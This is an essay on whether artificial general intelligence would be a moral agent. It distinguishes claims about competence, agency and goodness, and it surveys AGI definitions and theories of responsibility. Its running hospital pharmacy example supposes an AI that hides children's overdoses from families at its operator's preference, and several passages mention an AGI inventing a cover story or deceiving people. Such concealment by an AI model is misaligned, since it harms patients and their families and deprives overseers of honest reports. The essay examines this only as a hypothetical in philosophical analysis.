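# Artificial General Intelligence and Moral Agency: the Capacity to Act Ethically and Being Moral

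## The question, and three things it can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people can, though definitions differ on which tasks count. In philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can properly hold to moral standards, whether it acts well or badly. Adult human beings are the standard example, and for most of the subject's history they were the only one. People now disagree about whether an AGI would necessarily be a moral agent too, partly on substance and partly because they have different questions in mind.

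A short argument gives rise to the dispute. In its everyday form it runs:

1. An AGI can do whatever people can do.
2. People make moral judgements and act on them.
3. So an AGI must be a moral agent.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that because "morality is also a cognitive task", an AGI that outperforms at least half of skilled adults must have at least average human capacities for moral reasoning, forming moral intentions and reflecting on its own moral framework. Put this way, the claim looks almost true by definition, because a system that could do everything except weigh a promise against a patient's safety would not be fully general.

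Lu stops short of the everyday conclusion. For Lu, whether a system with all those capacities is also a moral agent depends on what autonomy requires, and Lu leaves that open. The caution is reasonable, because the argument needs the further premise that anything that can make moral judgements and act on them is a moral agent. Matching people's skills does not obviously give a system everything else people have. An AGI could know electoral law better than any voter and still have no vote, because a vote is a standing that a community gives someone, whatever their skill. The argument has a gap if moral agency is partly a standing of this kind, but not if it consists entirely in skills.

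The conclusion is also somewhat ambiguous. One reader finds it reassuring, thinking that a moral agent is a moral being and that a moral being will behave well. Another takes it to be about blame. A third takes it to mean only that the machine would be good at ethics.

### The competence, agency and goodness claims

Each of these readings corresponds to a different claim about every possible AGI.

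- The competence claim: necessarily, if a system is an AGI, then it can make moral judgements at least as well as people do.
- The agency claim: necessarily, if a system is an AGI, then it is a moral agent.
- The goodness claim: necessarily, if a system is an AGI, then it is morally good, or at least reliably acts well.

All three claims have the logical form □∀x(Gx → Fx), where the box means "necessarily", G stands for being an AGI, and F stands for the feature at issue. Each claim covers every AGI that anyone could build, including those that nobody ever will, so one possible AGI without the feature is enough to refute it. Even a thousand actual AGIs with the feature would not establish the claim, since they might have it for some other reason, such as their training.

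Each claim has a weaker version, on which AGIs will have the feature by default or in most cases. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes the two versions when discussing the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If Railton is right, very intelligent systems will probably acquire moral abilities as they learn, but it does not follow that they must. For a hospital deciding whether to install such a system, the weaker claim may well be the one that matters. A person can also reject all three claims in the list and still accept the even weaker claim that some AGI could be good.

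Several writers hold one of the three claims without the others. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi (2024), in *Investigation of the Ethical Agency of AGI*, come close to accepting the agency claim while rejecting the goodness claim. They place AGI in the highest of the philosopher James Moor's four grades of ethical agent, the "full ethical agent", but add that such an agent could learn human ethical principles, form its own, and end up with principles that contradict the human ones. Dung, writing about superintelligence (AI vastly superior to people in intellect), accepts that the competence claim might be true but rejects the goodness claim, since a system could be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and still not care.

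Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, reasons in the opposite direction, from goodness to competence. Sparks argues that a good AGI must be able to make moral judgements, because neither a goal its designers fix in advance nor a tally of human preferences can replace asking whether an action is good. People have at times collectively preferred terrible things. The argument does not imply that every AGI can make moral judgements. Nor does it imply that an AGI that can make them is good, since Sparks grants that moral judgements can be wrong.

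### The hospital pharmacy

Suppose a general-purpose AI system runs a hospital pharmacy. It checks prescriptions, calculates doses, orders stock and writes the monthly safety report. While reconciling its records, it finds that children's weights in pounds have been entered in a dosing table as if they were kilograms. Over several weeks, a number of children have received a little over twice the intended dose of a drug. Nobody else has noticed. The system corrects the table at once. Its operator, the company that runs the pharmacy, would rather not tell the doctors or the families, and the system has good evidence of this.

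The competence claim is about whether the system can tell what ought to be done. This takes more than spotting the faulty table. The system also has to recognize that the correction protects only future patients, that the families have a claim to know, that the company's embarrassment matters little by comparison, and perhaps that one child with weak kidneys needs a phone call tonight rather than a paragraph at the end of the month.

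Would the system be answerable for its choice? If it keeps quiet and a child comes to harm, the parents may blame the company, the engineers, and the hospital managers who signed the contract. The agency claim implies that, if the system is an AGI, the parents can properly blame it too.

An AGI might write a faultless memorandum on the duty to tell patients about errors and then file a safety report that mentions none. A much simpler program might disclose an error because its maker had set it to notify every ward whenever a dosing table changed. The right people would get the right information, but the program would be no more answerable for telling them than a smoke alarm is for ringing. A tired junior pharmacist in the same position might reason about the matter worse than most colleagues would and say nothing. That pharmacist has judged poorly and acted wrongly, but is still a moral agent.

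### Two senses of "moral"

The word "moral" makes these differences easy to miss. Frankena (1973) points out in *Ethics*, a textbook of moral philosophy, that it has two opposites. Often "moral" means "right" or "good", and its opposite is "immoral". But in phrases like "moral problem", "moral code" and "moral argument", it means "having to do with morality", and its opposite is "non-moral". Frankena's opening example is Socrates, who is in prison under sentence of death and asks whether he ought to accept his friends' offer to arrange his escape. His question is moral in the second sense even if he answers it wrongly and acts immorally.

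In the phrase "moral agent", "moral" means the opposite of "non-moral", not the opposite of "immoral". A murderer is immoral but is still a moral agent, which is why it makes sense to condemn him. A landslide may kill far more people, but it is not a moral agent, because it is not the kind of thing that can be judged moral or immoral.

Asking whether an AGI would be moral can therefore mean asking whether it would be open to moral assessment at all, as the murderer is, or whether it would be judged favorably. Dung's title uses "moral" to mean the opposite of "immoral". Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi's question about "ethical agency" is mainly whether an AGI is open to assessment. Their "yes" and Dung's "no" are compatible, so a reader who took them for a contradiction would have missed this difference.

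"Moral judgement" can mislead in a similar way. Sparks notes that researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build ethical behaviour into machines, often use the term for any judgement that matters morally, such as a medical diagnosis or a reoffending risk score. Sparks reserves it for judgements with moral content, about what is right or good. When the pharmacy system calculates a dose, a child's life may depend on the result, but the calculation is only arithmetic. "The families ought to know" has moral content. The competence claim is about judgements with moral content, so a system's skill at calculating doses is no evidence for it.

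### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, so others have obligations to it. It does not have to be a moral agent, which is a being that has obligations to others. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and most people would say the same of a dog.

Discussions of AGI often move between moral agency and moral patienthood. Boden (2017), in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, asks whether people would, or should, accept a human-level AGI as a member of their moral community. The first consequence Boden lists concerns patienthood, since the AGI would receive the kind of moral concern people give to animals. None of the three claims is about receiving moral concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats moral competence separately from moral agency and from moral status, which means counting morally.

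The topics do overlap, though, which makes the agency claim harder to assess. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* makes accountability central to the meaning of moral agency, and holds that praise and censure make sense only towards beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. If so, nobody can tell whether an AGI is a moral agent without first finding out whether it is conscious, which a test of intelligence does not reveal. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent can have the capacities that moral agency needs without being conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further and derive status from such capacities. They take two "moral powers" from the political philosopher John Rawls, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that a machine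 with both would be a person with claims on others, and so more than a moral patient, even if it felt nothing.

### Capacities and settled dispositions

All these authors describe agency in terms of what a being is able to do or feel, which is different from whether it behaves well. A capacity is what a being can do, given the opportunity, while a settled disposition is what it reliably tends to do, even when it loses something by doing so. A pharmacist who can own up to mistakes but regularly hides them has the capacity for honesty but lacks the disposition. One honest report, if it was not a fluke, is enough to show that a pharmacist can own up. Showing that the pharmacist is honest takes a record of such reports, and the cases where owning up was awkward matter most.

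The usual definitions of AGI cover only a system's capacities. A system that has every capacity people have could tell the families about the overdoses or invent a plausible story to hide them. The competence claim is also about capacities, and the agency claim mostly is. On Semler's account, for instance, a moral agent must be capable of action, possess moral concepts and be responsive to moral reasons, and a being can meet those conditions and still act badly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the moral powers must persist over time, so a running copy of a program that lasts a few minutes might not have them. Only the goodness claim is about a settled disposition, so it needs support from something besides the definition of AGI.

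Lu crosses this line, without noting it, by including "moral intentionality" among the capacities that a competent AGI must have. Lu defines this as intending to do what is right according to principles that the system has worked out for itself. Such an intention seems more like a disposition than a task at which a system might match the average adult. Anyone who accepts this item has already accepted part of what the goodness claim needs, although an AGI's own principles might turn out to be bad.

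### Why the question is live

Until recently all of this concerned machines that nobody expected soon. In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems already exist. They mean large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In a reply in the same journal, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which these models generate text explains their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose any intelligence.

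If Chen and colleagues are right, the three claims have consequences for systems that people use today. Someone who thinks that AGI exists and accepts the agency claim must conclude that some programs are already moral agents. Anyone who finds that absurd must give up one of the two premises. Lu would give up the existence of AGI, holding that present LLMs are at most a rudimentary form of it and cannot reason morally. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also deny that present systems have the moral powers, but they do not base this on a lack of intelligence. They think that an artificial person would need no more than competent general intelligence, but expect the moral powers to appear only where developers deliberately build them in. If moral agency requires those powers, the agency claim is false on their view.

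The commentary seems to leave room for the same answer. Will Conner criticizes it in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He reports its position as that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. On that view, the pharmacy system could be as intelligent as the pharmacists it replaced, and the parents might still have only the company to blame.

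## Whether moral judgement is among the tasks a general intelligence must perform

Of the three claims, the competence claim has the simplest argument in its favour. It starts like the everyday argument but concludes less:

1. An AGI can do every cognitive task that people can do.
2. Making moral judgements is a cognitive task that people can do.
3. So an AGI can make moral judgements.

This argument from generality is valid, but it depends on the word "every". If an AGI only has to manage most human cognitive tasks, moral judgement could be one of those it fails at, and the conclusion no longer follows. Defenders usually treat the first premise as true by definition, but whether it is depends on which definition of AGI they use.

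### What definitions of AGI require

One of the broadest definitions comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

Here μ ranges over the environments that a computer could simulate, V_μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The score is a weighted sum of these expected rewards, with simpler environments counting for more.

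Legg and Hutter's definition has no separate term for morality. They wanted it to apply whatever an agent's senses, surroundings or goals, and they use rewards because a task can't be explained in words to a rat or an arbitrary machine. Some environments in the sum will reward sound moral verdicts, and an agent with the highest possible score would do well in those too. But such environments presumably take a long program to describe, and every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. An agent could fail all of them and hardly lower its score. An environment that rewards cruelty also has the same weight as an equally simple one that rewards kindness. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a general intelligence must be competent at moral judgement.

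OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Many jobs, such as those of nurses, judges and pharmacists, involve moral judgement, so a system that outperformed people at most jobs would presumably have to exercise much of it. But "most" allows exceptions, and these could be the jobs where moral judgement matters most. Altman's (2026) more recent statement of the company's aims, *Our principles*, keeps AGI as the mission without defining it again. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects that as AI becomes more capable, people will be the ones to apply judgement and bring values, care and responsibility to the work. This would be a strange expectation if AGI included moral judgement by definition.

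Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches many earlier definitions, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Lu's argument uses the same threshold. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect the figure to be very high but short of 100 per cent, partly because people are generally intelligent even though each person's abilities are uneven.

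This last point gives good reason to doubt the first premise even as an account of what "general" means. No single person can do every cognitive task that people can do, so requiring literally every task would disqualify every human being. Someone with terrible moral judgement may be an excellent engineer and planner, and few would deny that this person has general intelligence. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous, and this warning makes sense only if a system can have the first without the second.

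In one sentence that favours the premise, Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Moral judgement is surely something people can typically do. But this test is hard to reconcile with requiring only "most" tasks, and it raises the question of whom to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they would leave out people who cannot read English. There is no agreed way to choose the adults who are skilled at moral judgement.

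*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions morality by name. It defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Systems are scored on ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from over a century of cognitive test results, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. The domains range from general knowledge and mathematics to auditory processing and speed. None of them is moral judgement, but general knowledge includes an item called "commonsense", worth 2 per cent of the total. To earn it, a system must score above 80 per cent on the Commonsense Morality part of the ETHICS benchmark and pass a test of everyday physical knowledge. One sample question is whether people would typically get angry at someone who burned children for fun.

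This definition implies only a weak version of the competence claim. Predicting that people would be angry is a psychological task, and a system could do it correctly without judging that burning children is wrong, much as an anthropologist can report a taboo without sharing it. The item also has little to do with how general a system is. By Hendrycks and colleagues' own scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the full 2 per cent in 2023 while reaching only 27 per cent overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, counts it as a strength that prior psychological theory fixes the ten domains, because this prevents anyone from quietly narrowing the list after seeing how a system did. The same constraint also prevents anyone from quietly adding moral judgement.

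*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, has a different list of ten. It includes social cognition, which covers cooperation, negotiation, persuasion, deception, and understanding and acting on social norms. On this account, an AGI must be able to deceive people but need not be able to judge whether it should. Understanding norms would not be enough for that judgement, because norms can be bad. The pharmacy staff, for example, may expect one another to keep quiet about errors. The framework treats alignment with human values separately, as a matter of what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

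Chen and colleagues, who think that AGI has already arrived, define it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". They dismiss the demand for bodily skills as an anthropocentric bias, which Daniel Story, in the discussion on Daily Nous, finds puzzling because their own definition measures machines against people. Anyone who thinks a system can be generally intelligent without motor control needs to explain why it must be capable of moral judgement.

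Some definitions of AGI imply the competence claim, provided that moral judgement is a cognitive skill. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who say AGI arrives when an AI can "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". An older definition, which Morris and colleagues trace to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, has much the same implication. It describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Both definitions are informal. The definitions that researchers have made detailed enough to measure include little or no moral judgement, perhaps because it is hard to score.

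Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that any list of the tasks a general intelligence must perform reflects somebody's view of what is valuable, since the word "intelligent" both describes behaviour and commends it. If they are right, no neutral fact settles whether moral judgement belongs on the list. If a committee added it, any general intelligence would be competent at moral judgement by definition, though no machine would have changed.

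### Judging, promising and apologising

The second premise looks safer. Working out whether the families ought to know about the overdoses takes memory, attention and inference, so it seems to be a cognitive task. Sparks notes that some philosophers think moral judgements are a kind of desire. Even these philosophers can agree that people do a good deal of thinking before making one.

Some moral tasks, however, require more than thinking. A triage nurse ranks the patients in a waiting room by how urgently they need treatment. A machine that reliably produces the same ranking has done the same task, because triage is result-defined, meaning that only the correctness of the ranking matters. Other tasks are standing-dependent, meaning that who performs them and in what role also matters. A wedding guest who reads out the registrar's words does not marry the couple. Promising, apologising, testifying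 and taking responsibility seem to be standing-dependent.

Suppose the pharmacy system writes to the families to apologise for the overdoses and to promise that a second person will check every child's dose from now on. The letter may well create a promise, but the promise is the company's, just as it would be if a clerk had typed the letter. To make a promise of its own, the system would have to take on an obligation that the families could hold it to or release it from. To apologise on its own behalf, it would have to accept a share of the blame, and the original mistake may not have been its own. Similarly, a court can use the system's log as evidence, as it might use a thermometer reading, but a witness who testifies also vouches for the account and is answerable if it is false.

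So a system that produces the right words has not thereby promised or apologised, but this does not rule out a machine ever doing so. Companies make promises and apologies all the time, though most people would say that a company has no mind. People gave companies the standing to do this through law and custom, and might one day give it to machines. In the pharmacy as it is, the system can do the thinking that the company relies on others to do. But the company has the standing to promise, which the system perhaps lacks.

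A defender of the argument from generality can reply that promising is not itself a cognitive task and that only the thinking behind it is. That thinking includes deciding what to promise, estimating whether one can keep the promise, and finding words that a frightened parent will understand. This reply seems right, and it protects the second premise, but it limits the argument to the thinking. If the defender counts promising itself among the tasks, then an AGI must have the standing to promise, and no test of performance could show that a system was an AGI, because a system without that standing could write the same letter as a system with it.

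Machine ethicists disagree about how much a machine takes on when it takes over such work. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires some form of moral agency when people do it, then whoever automates it delegates a moral role to the machine. In the same paper, Susan and Michael Anderson hold that a machine could make ethical decisions and act on them while lacking what makes people responsible for theirs. They welcome this, because the blame then goes to the machine's designers and builders. The two views are compatible if a machine can take on a moral role without taking on the responsibility. For example, deciding which families to call tonight might be the system's job even if the company has to answer for the results.

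Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, comes closest to the argument from generality. Rosas takes human-level intelligence to be the ability to have knowledge in any domain of facts, including facts about social relationships. On this view, an AI that reaches human-level intelligence will have the status of a person and will need moral knowledge. But the AI could still lack that knowledge, just as a new hospital manager needs to know employment law on the first day and may not know any.

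Moral judgement in the narrow sense, reaching a verdict about what ought to be done, looks result-defined. Nobody needs an office or a licence to judge that the families ought to know. One might still doubt that a machine can judge anything, on the ground that it never really acts. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automated car factory that a worker starts by pressing a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute that nobody designed. Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible for the result, but argues that the robots decided nothing, since their program allowed for such adaptations from the beginning and, unlike a living organism, they could not refuse the input that started them.

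This seems to prove less than Calderonio wants. A pharmacist also starts work when a prescription arrives, and still uses their own judgement. The power to refuse may matter a great deal for agency, but a system does not obviously need it to be right about what the company owes the families.

### Why a good AGI would need moral judgement

Sparks starts from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem, rather than from a list of tasks. A capable machine with a fixed goal may pursue it in disastrous ways, much as Midas lost his food, his drink and his daughter after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer, for example, might give everyone tumours to run more experiments. Russell's remedy is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about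 them by watching people.

Sparks considers this a partial solution, because some people enjoy the suffering of others. Russell expects that such preferences will carry less weight, since they conflict with other people's. Sparks thinks evil preferences should carry no weight, even if everybody shares them.

For a chess player who is trying to win, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, so a designer can replace "good" with something that a machine can calculate. The designer of a general system has no such substitute. Sparks concludes that, to be good, a general system must be able to question even its own motives. An agent with this "reflective distance" can treat its inclination to do something as a proposal that it may accept or reject.

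Sparks sets a demanding standard. A machine that mechanically applied a moral theory would not meet it, even if the theory were correct, because it could not question whether following the theory was right. The same goes for a machine trained to predict people's moral verdicts, which would also tend to preserve the errors of one time and place. Even Russell's machine falls short if it can become certain of what people want and then has nothing left to question.

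The argument covers only good AGI, and the Midas problem suggests that some AGIs would lack moral judgement. The machine that gives everyone tumours is frightening because it is very good at oncology and logistics but never reconsiders its goal. If such a machine were impossible, designers would not need to guard against it.

Even for good AGI, the argument shows only that somebody has to ask whether a goal is good, and a person could do that. A hospital might let the system make proposals and leave the decisions to an ethics committee, whose members would make moral judgements themselves rather than just add up preferences. But Ben Byford, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, explains that in many domains there is too much data, and too little time, for a person to make a considered decision. Sparks's conclusion is hard to resist for a general system that works at such speed, though a committee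 might be enough for one that files a monthly safety report.

### Universal explainers

A more ambitious argument would close the gap that "most" and "almost all" leave open. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), holds that people are universal explainers: anything that can create explanations as people do can, in principle, come to understand whatever there is to understand. The comparison is with universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run if they have enough time and memory. Deutsch also believes that there is objective moral knowledge and that people improve it as they improve science, by guessing and criticizing. Together these views yield an argument about every AGI:

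1. An AGI is a universal explainer.
2. A universal explainer can create any explanatory knowledge.
3. Moral knowledge is explanatory knowledge.
4. So an AGI can create moral knowledge.

If the argument is sound, an AGI must be able to learn moral judgement, because an explainer that could never understand ethics would not be universal.

The conclusion is weaker than the competence claim, because being able to create knowledge is different from having it. On Deutsch's view a six-year-old is a universal explainer, but a hospital would not let a six-year-old decide what to tell the families. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, similarly requires that an AGI be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Such a system might be able to learn moral judgement without having learned it yet.

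Time is a further difficulty. Kenny Easwaran, in the discussion on Daily Nous, doubts that Alan Turing would have extended his theory of universal computation to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate any other machine but generally runs much more slowly, and intelligent behaviour may have to be quick enough for the situation. The child with weak kidneys needs a phone call tonight, so a system that took a year to work this out would not match an ordinary pharmacist.

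Philosophers who deny that there is any moral knowledge can dispute the third premise too. But they should find the competence claim easier to accept, because if people have no moral knowledge, a machine has less to match.

Under the first premise, a machine that passed every test without creating explanations would not be an AGI in Deutsch's sense. He insists that a machine can get better at pretending to think without getting closer to thinking.

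### Imitation and the capacity for moral action

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi uses a similar distinction to criticise current research, arguing that many researchers mistakenly assume a machine only has to produce intelligent behaviour to be as intelligent as a human. In Hattiangadi's view, they will most likely build an "ersatz-AGI" in the near future. Such a system would mimic intelligent behaviour but, unlike a true AGI, would lack the capacities that make up human intelligence, most notably any capacity for moral action.

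The view that performance alone does not make a system intelligent has wide support. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin brings up an old counterexample, a vast look-up table containing a suitable reply to anything anyone might type. It would do as well as a person in any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) likewise rejects performance-based definitions, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they leave out the internal design that makes a system intelligent. Morris and colleagues defend a performance-based definition. They exclude consciousness and humanlike understanding because scientists have no agreed way to detect them in a machine.

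Hattiangadi's definition makes the capacity for moral action a condition for counting as an AGI, so every AGI has it, just as every licensed pharmacist has passed the licensing exam. The definition therefore doesn't show whether a particular machine has the capacity. Before a hospital could classify its system as an AGI, it would have to find out whether the system is capable of moral action.

A stricter definition can still be an improvement. Chemists were right to define gold in a way that excludes pyrite, because the two differ in many respects besides the one first noticed. Similarly, if the capacity for moral action were inseparable from, say, understanding other people or planning over many years, a machine without that capacity would fail at those things too, and Hattiangadi's definition would capture a real difference. But the ersatz-AGI would then fall short at some ordinary tasks,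 and a definition that required every cognitive task would already exclude it. If it fell short at none of them, even tests of moral reasoning could not distinguish it from a true AGI, and the difference would have to lie in how the machine arrives at its answers or in what kind of thing it is.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon worry about arguments that use "intelligence" in two senses, and "AGI" can be used that way too. Someone who hears from one philosopher that every AGI is capable of moral action, and from another that AGI is already here, may conclude that today's chatbots are capable of moral action. This follows only if both philosophers mean the same thing by "AGI". If the standard is "almost all cognitive tasks", it is easier to argue that AGI has arrived but harder to show that it must have any moral capacity. The reverse is true of Hattiangadi's standard.

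## What makes something a moral agent

An AGI that was good at moral judgement would still not be a moral agent if moral agency requires something more. Whether an AGI would be a moral agent therefore depends on what moral agency requires. Assessing each proposed condition means asking whether a moral agent must meet it and whether having general intelligence ensures that a system meets it.

### From toasters to full ethical agents

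*Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) sets out the four grades of James Moor's classification of ethical agents. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, such as a computer with the millennium bug, which misdated the years after 1999. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical principles and adapts them to the situation, as Isaac Asimov's fictional robots do with their three laws. A full ethical agent also has features that people ordinarily attribute to one another, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi place AGI in this top grade.

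*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) illustrates the lower grades with three toasters. One burns people's hands. Another has a warning light that its designers added for safety. The third turns the light on because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. Formosa and colleagues consider even the third very limited, since it can only make toast and work a light. In their view, explicit ethical agency comes in degrees, and only a system that exercised it over a wide enough range of new cases might count as a moral agent. Generality therefore matters, but the cases must be ethical ones, and a very versatile system might deliberate about none of those.

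Arvan thinks it plausible, though not uncontroversial, that only an AGI would have the features of a full ethical agent. The claim that AGIs would be moral agents requires the converse, that any AGI would have those features. This doesn't follow, just as most people with medical training are not surgeons even though all surgeons need that training. One type of AGI that Arvan considers, "inhuman" AGI, learns or carries out moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way people do.

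Whether an AGI would be a moral agent depends on how strictly the term is defined. Arvan quotes an encyclopedia entry that describes a range of standards. The weakest requires only the capacity to conform to moral requirements, even if purely from fear of punishment. A middle position requires altruistic impulses. The strongest, which comes from Immanuel Kant, requires the ability to rise above one's feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. An AGI would easily meet the weakest standard, since a system that can write a report can write an honest one. It is much harder to say whether an AGI would meet Kant's standard, and Kant himself thought that nobody could identify with certainty a single human action done purely from duty.

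Arvan does not choose between these and uses "artificial moral agent" as a term of art. Similarly, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several authors borrow "agent" from software engineering and use it in a sense that raises no questions of responsibility or rights. That sense leaves out too much for the agency claim, because the parents in the pharmacy case want to know whom they can blame. Most people also seem to mean more by the word. Arvan cites research by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart in which people readily called the actions of simple AI systems wrongful, but blamed only systems sophisticated enough to understand what others are thinking.

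### Moral agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) deliberately define moral agency without reference to the mind. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without an outside stimulus (autonomy) and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). An observer sets a threshold on some feature of the agent's behaviour. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any of them violates it. Animals, organizations and programs can be moral agents in this sense, even without free will, mental states or responsibility.

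In the pharmacy, the threshold might be a maximum dose for each child's weight. If the doubled doses exceeded it, the system counted as evil for several weeks because its table was in the wrong units, and so did any conscientious pharmacist who relied on the same table. "Evil" is a strange word for this, but the classification lets a hospital identify what is doing the harm and take it out of service before anyone has settled who is to blame.

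Nearly every AGI would qualify. A system that could never learn would hardly be general, and adding a timer would give this kind of autonomy to a system that sat idle between questions. Unfortunately, much ordinary software would also qualify.

Whether something qualifies as a moral agent also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this idea to argue against them. A user sees a program acting on its own, but its designer may see that a fixed table controls everything it does. The paper argues that a program that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This argument may also rule out people, who cannot modify the laws that govern their brain cells. But it does show that Floridi and Sanders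 are answering a different question from their opponents, who are asking who is responsible for the harm.

### Being able to respond to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Responsiveness has two parts: receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. A responsible agent must recognize reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. The standard for reactivity is much lower. It is enough that in some possible situation the same process would have led the agent to act differently because there was good reason to.

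They have good reason to set the second standard so low. A pharmacist who knows that the families ought to hear about the overdoses but says nothing has failed to act on a reason. If responsibility required people to act reliably on the reasons they recognize, this failure would excuse the pharmacist from blame.

Criminal courts make a similar distinction when a defendant pleads insanity. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, the defence succeeds if a disease of the mind kept the defendant from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, the test is whether he lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. These two capacities closely resemble receptivity and reactivity. Neither test depends on whether he behaved well. The Code also excludes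 any mental disease whose only symptom is repeated crime, so a long record of wrongdoing does not by itself excuse the wrongdoer.

By the same reasoning, a system that hid the overdoses could still be a moral agent. If it knew that the families had a right to be told, and could have told them, those facts would be grounds for blaming it.

Fischer and Ravizza also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. Defenders of the agency claim can use this premise to build what may be their best argument.

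1. An AGI can recognize moral reasons.
2. An AGI can change what it does in response to some of the reasons it recognizes.
3. Whatever can react to some of the reasons it recognizes can react to any of them.
4. So an AGI can react to moral reasons.

Most measurable definitions of AGI do not guarantee the first premise, the competence claim. The second seems safe, because no system could do a wide range of tasks without adjusting to deadlines, costs and new information. The third is the weak one, even for people. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if his house caught fire. His ability to react to the fire doesn't show that he could have gone to the wedding.

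In a machine, moral judgement could be completely separate from action. Engineers might build a pharmacy system whose planning component receives prices, stock levels and instructions, but never the output of the component that makes moral judgements. The system would write a good essay on the duty to disclose errors, but it would disclose an error only when instructed to, and because of the instruction rather than the families' right to know. It could still match people on every test of thinking. If moral agency requires reactivity to moral reasons, the possibility of such an AGI refutes the agency claim.

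### Corporations as a precedent

People hold some things other than human beings responsible, including companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. The ferry's operator had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness", yet no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit and argues that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap between the harm and the responsibility assigned for it.

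An entity is a fit target for blame only if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to its judgements, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choice. As List notes, the lack of anyone else to blame is not enough. A hurricane is not blameworthy even when no person is responsible for the damage it does. A well-organized company, by contrast, can meet these conditions through its ethics committees and compliance departments. It is also what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and expect reasons in return.

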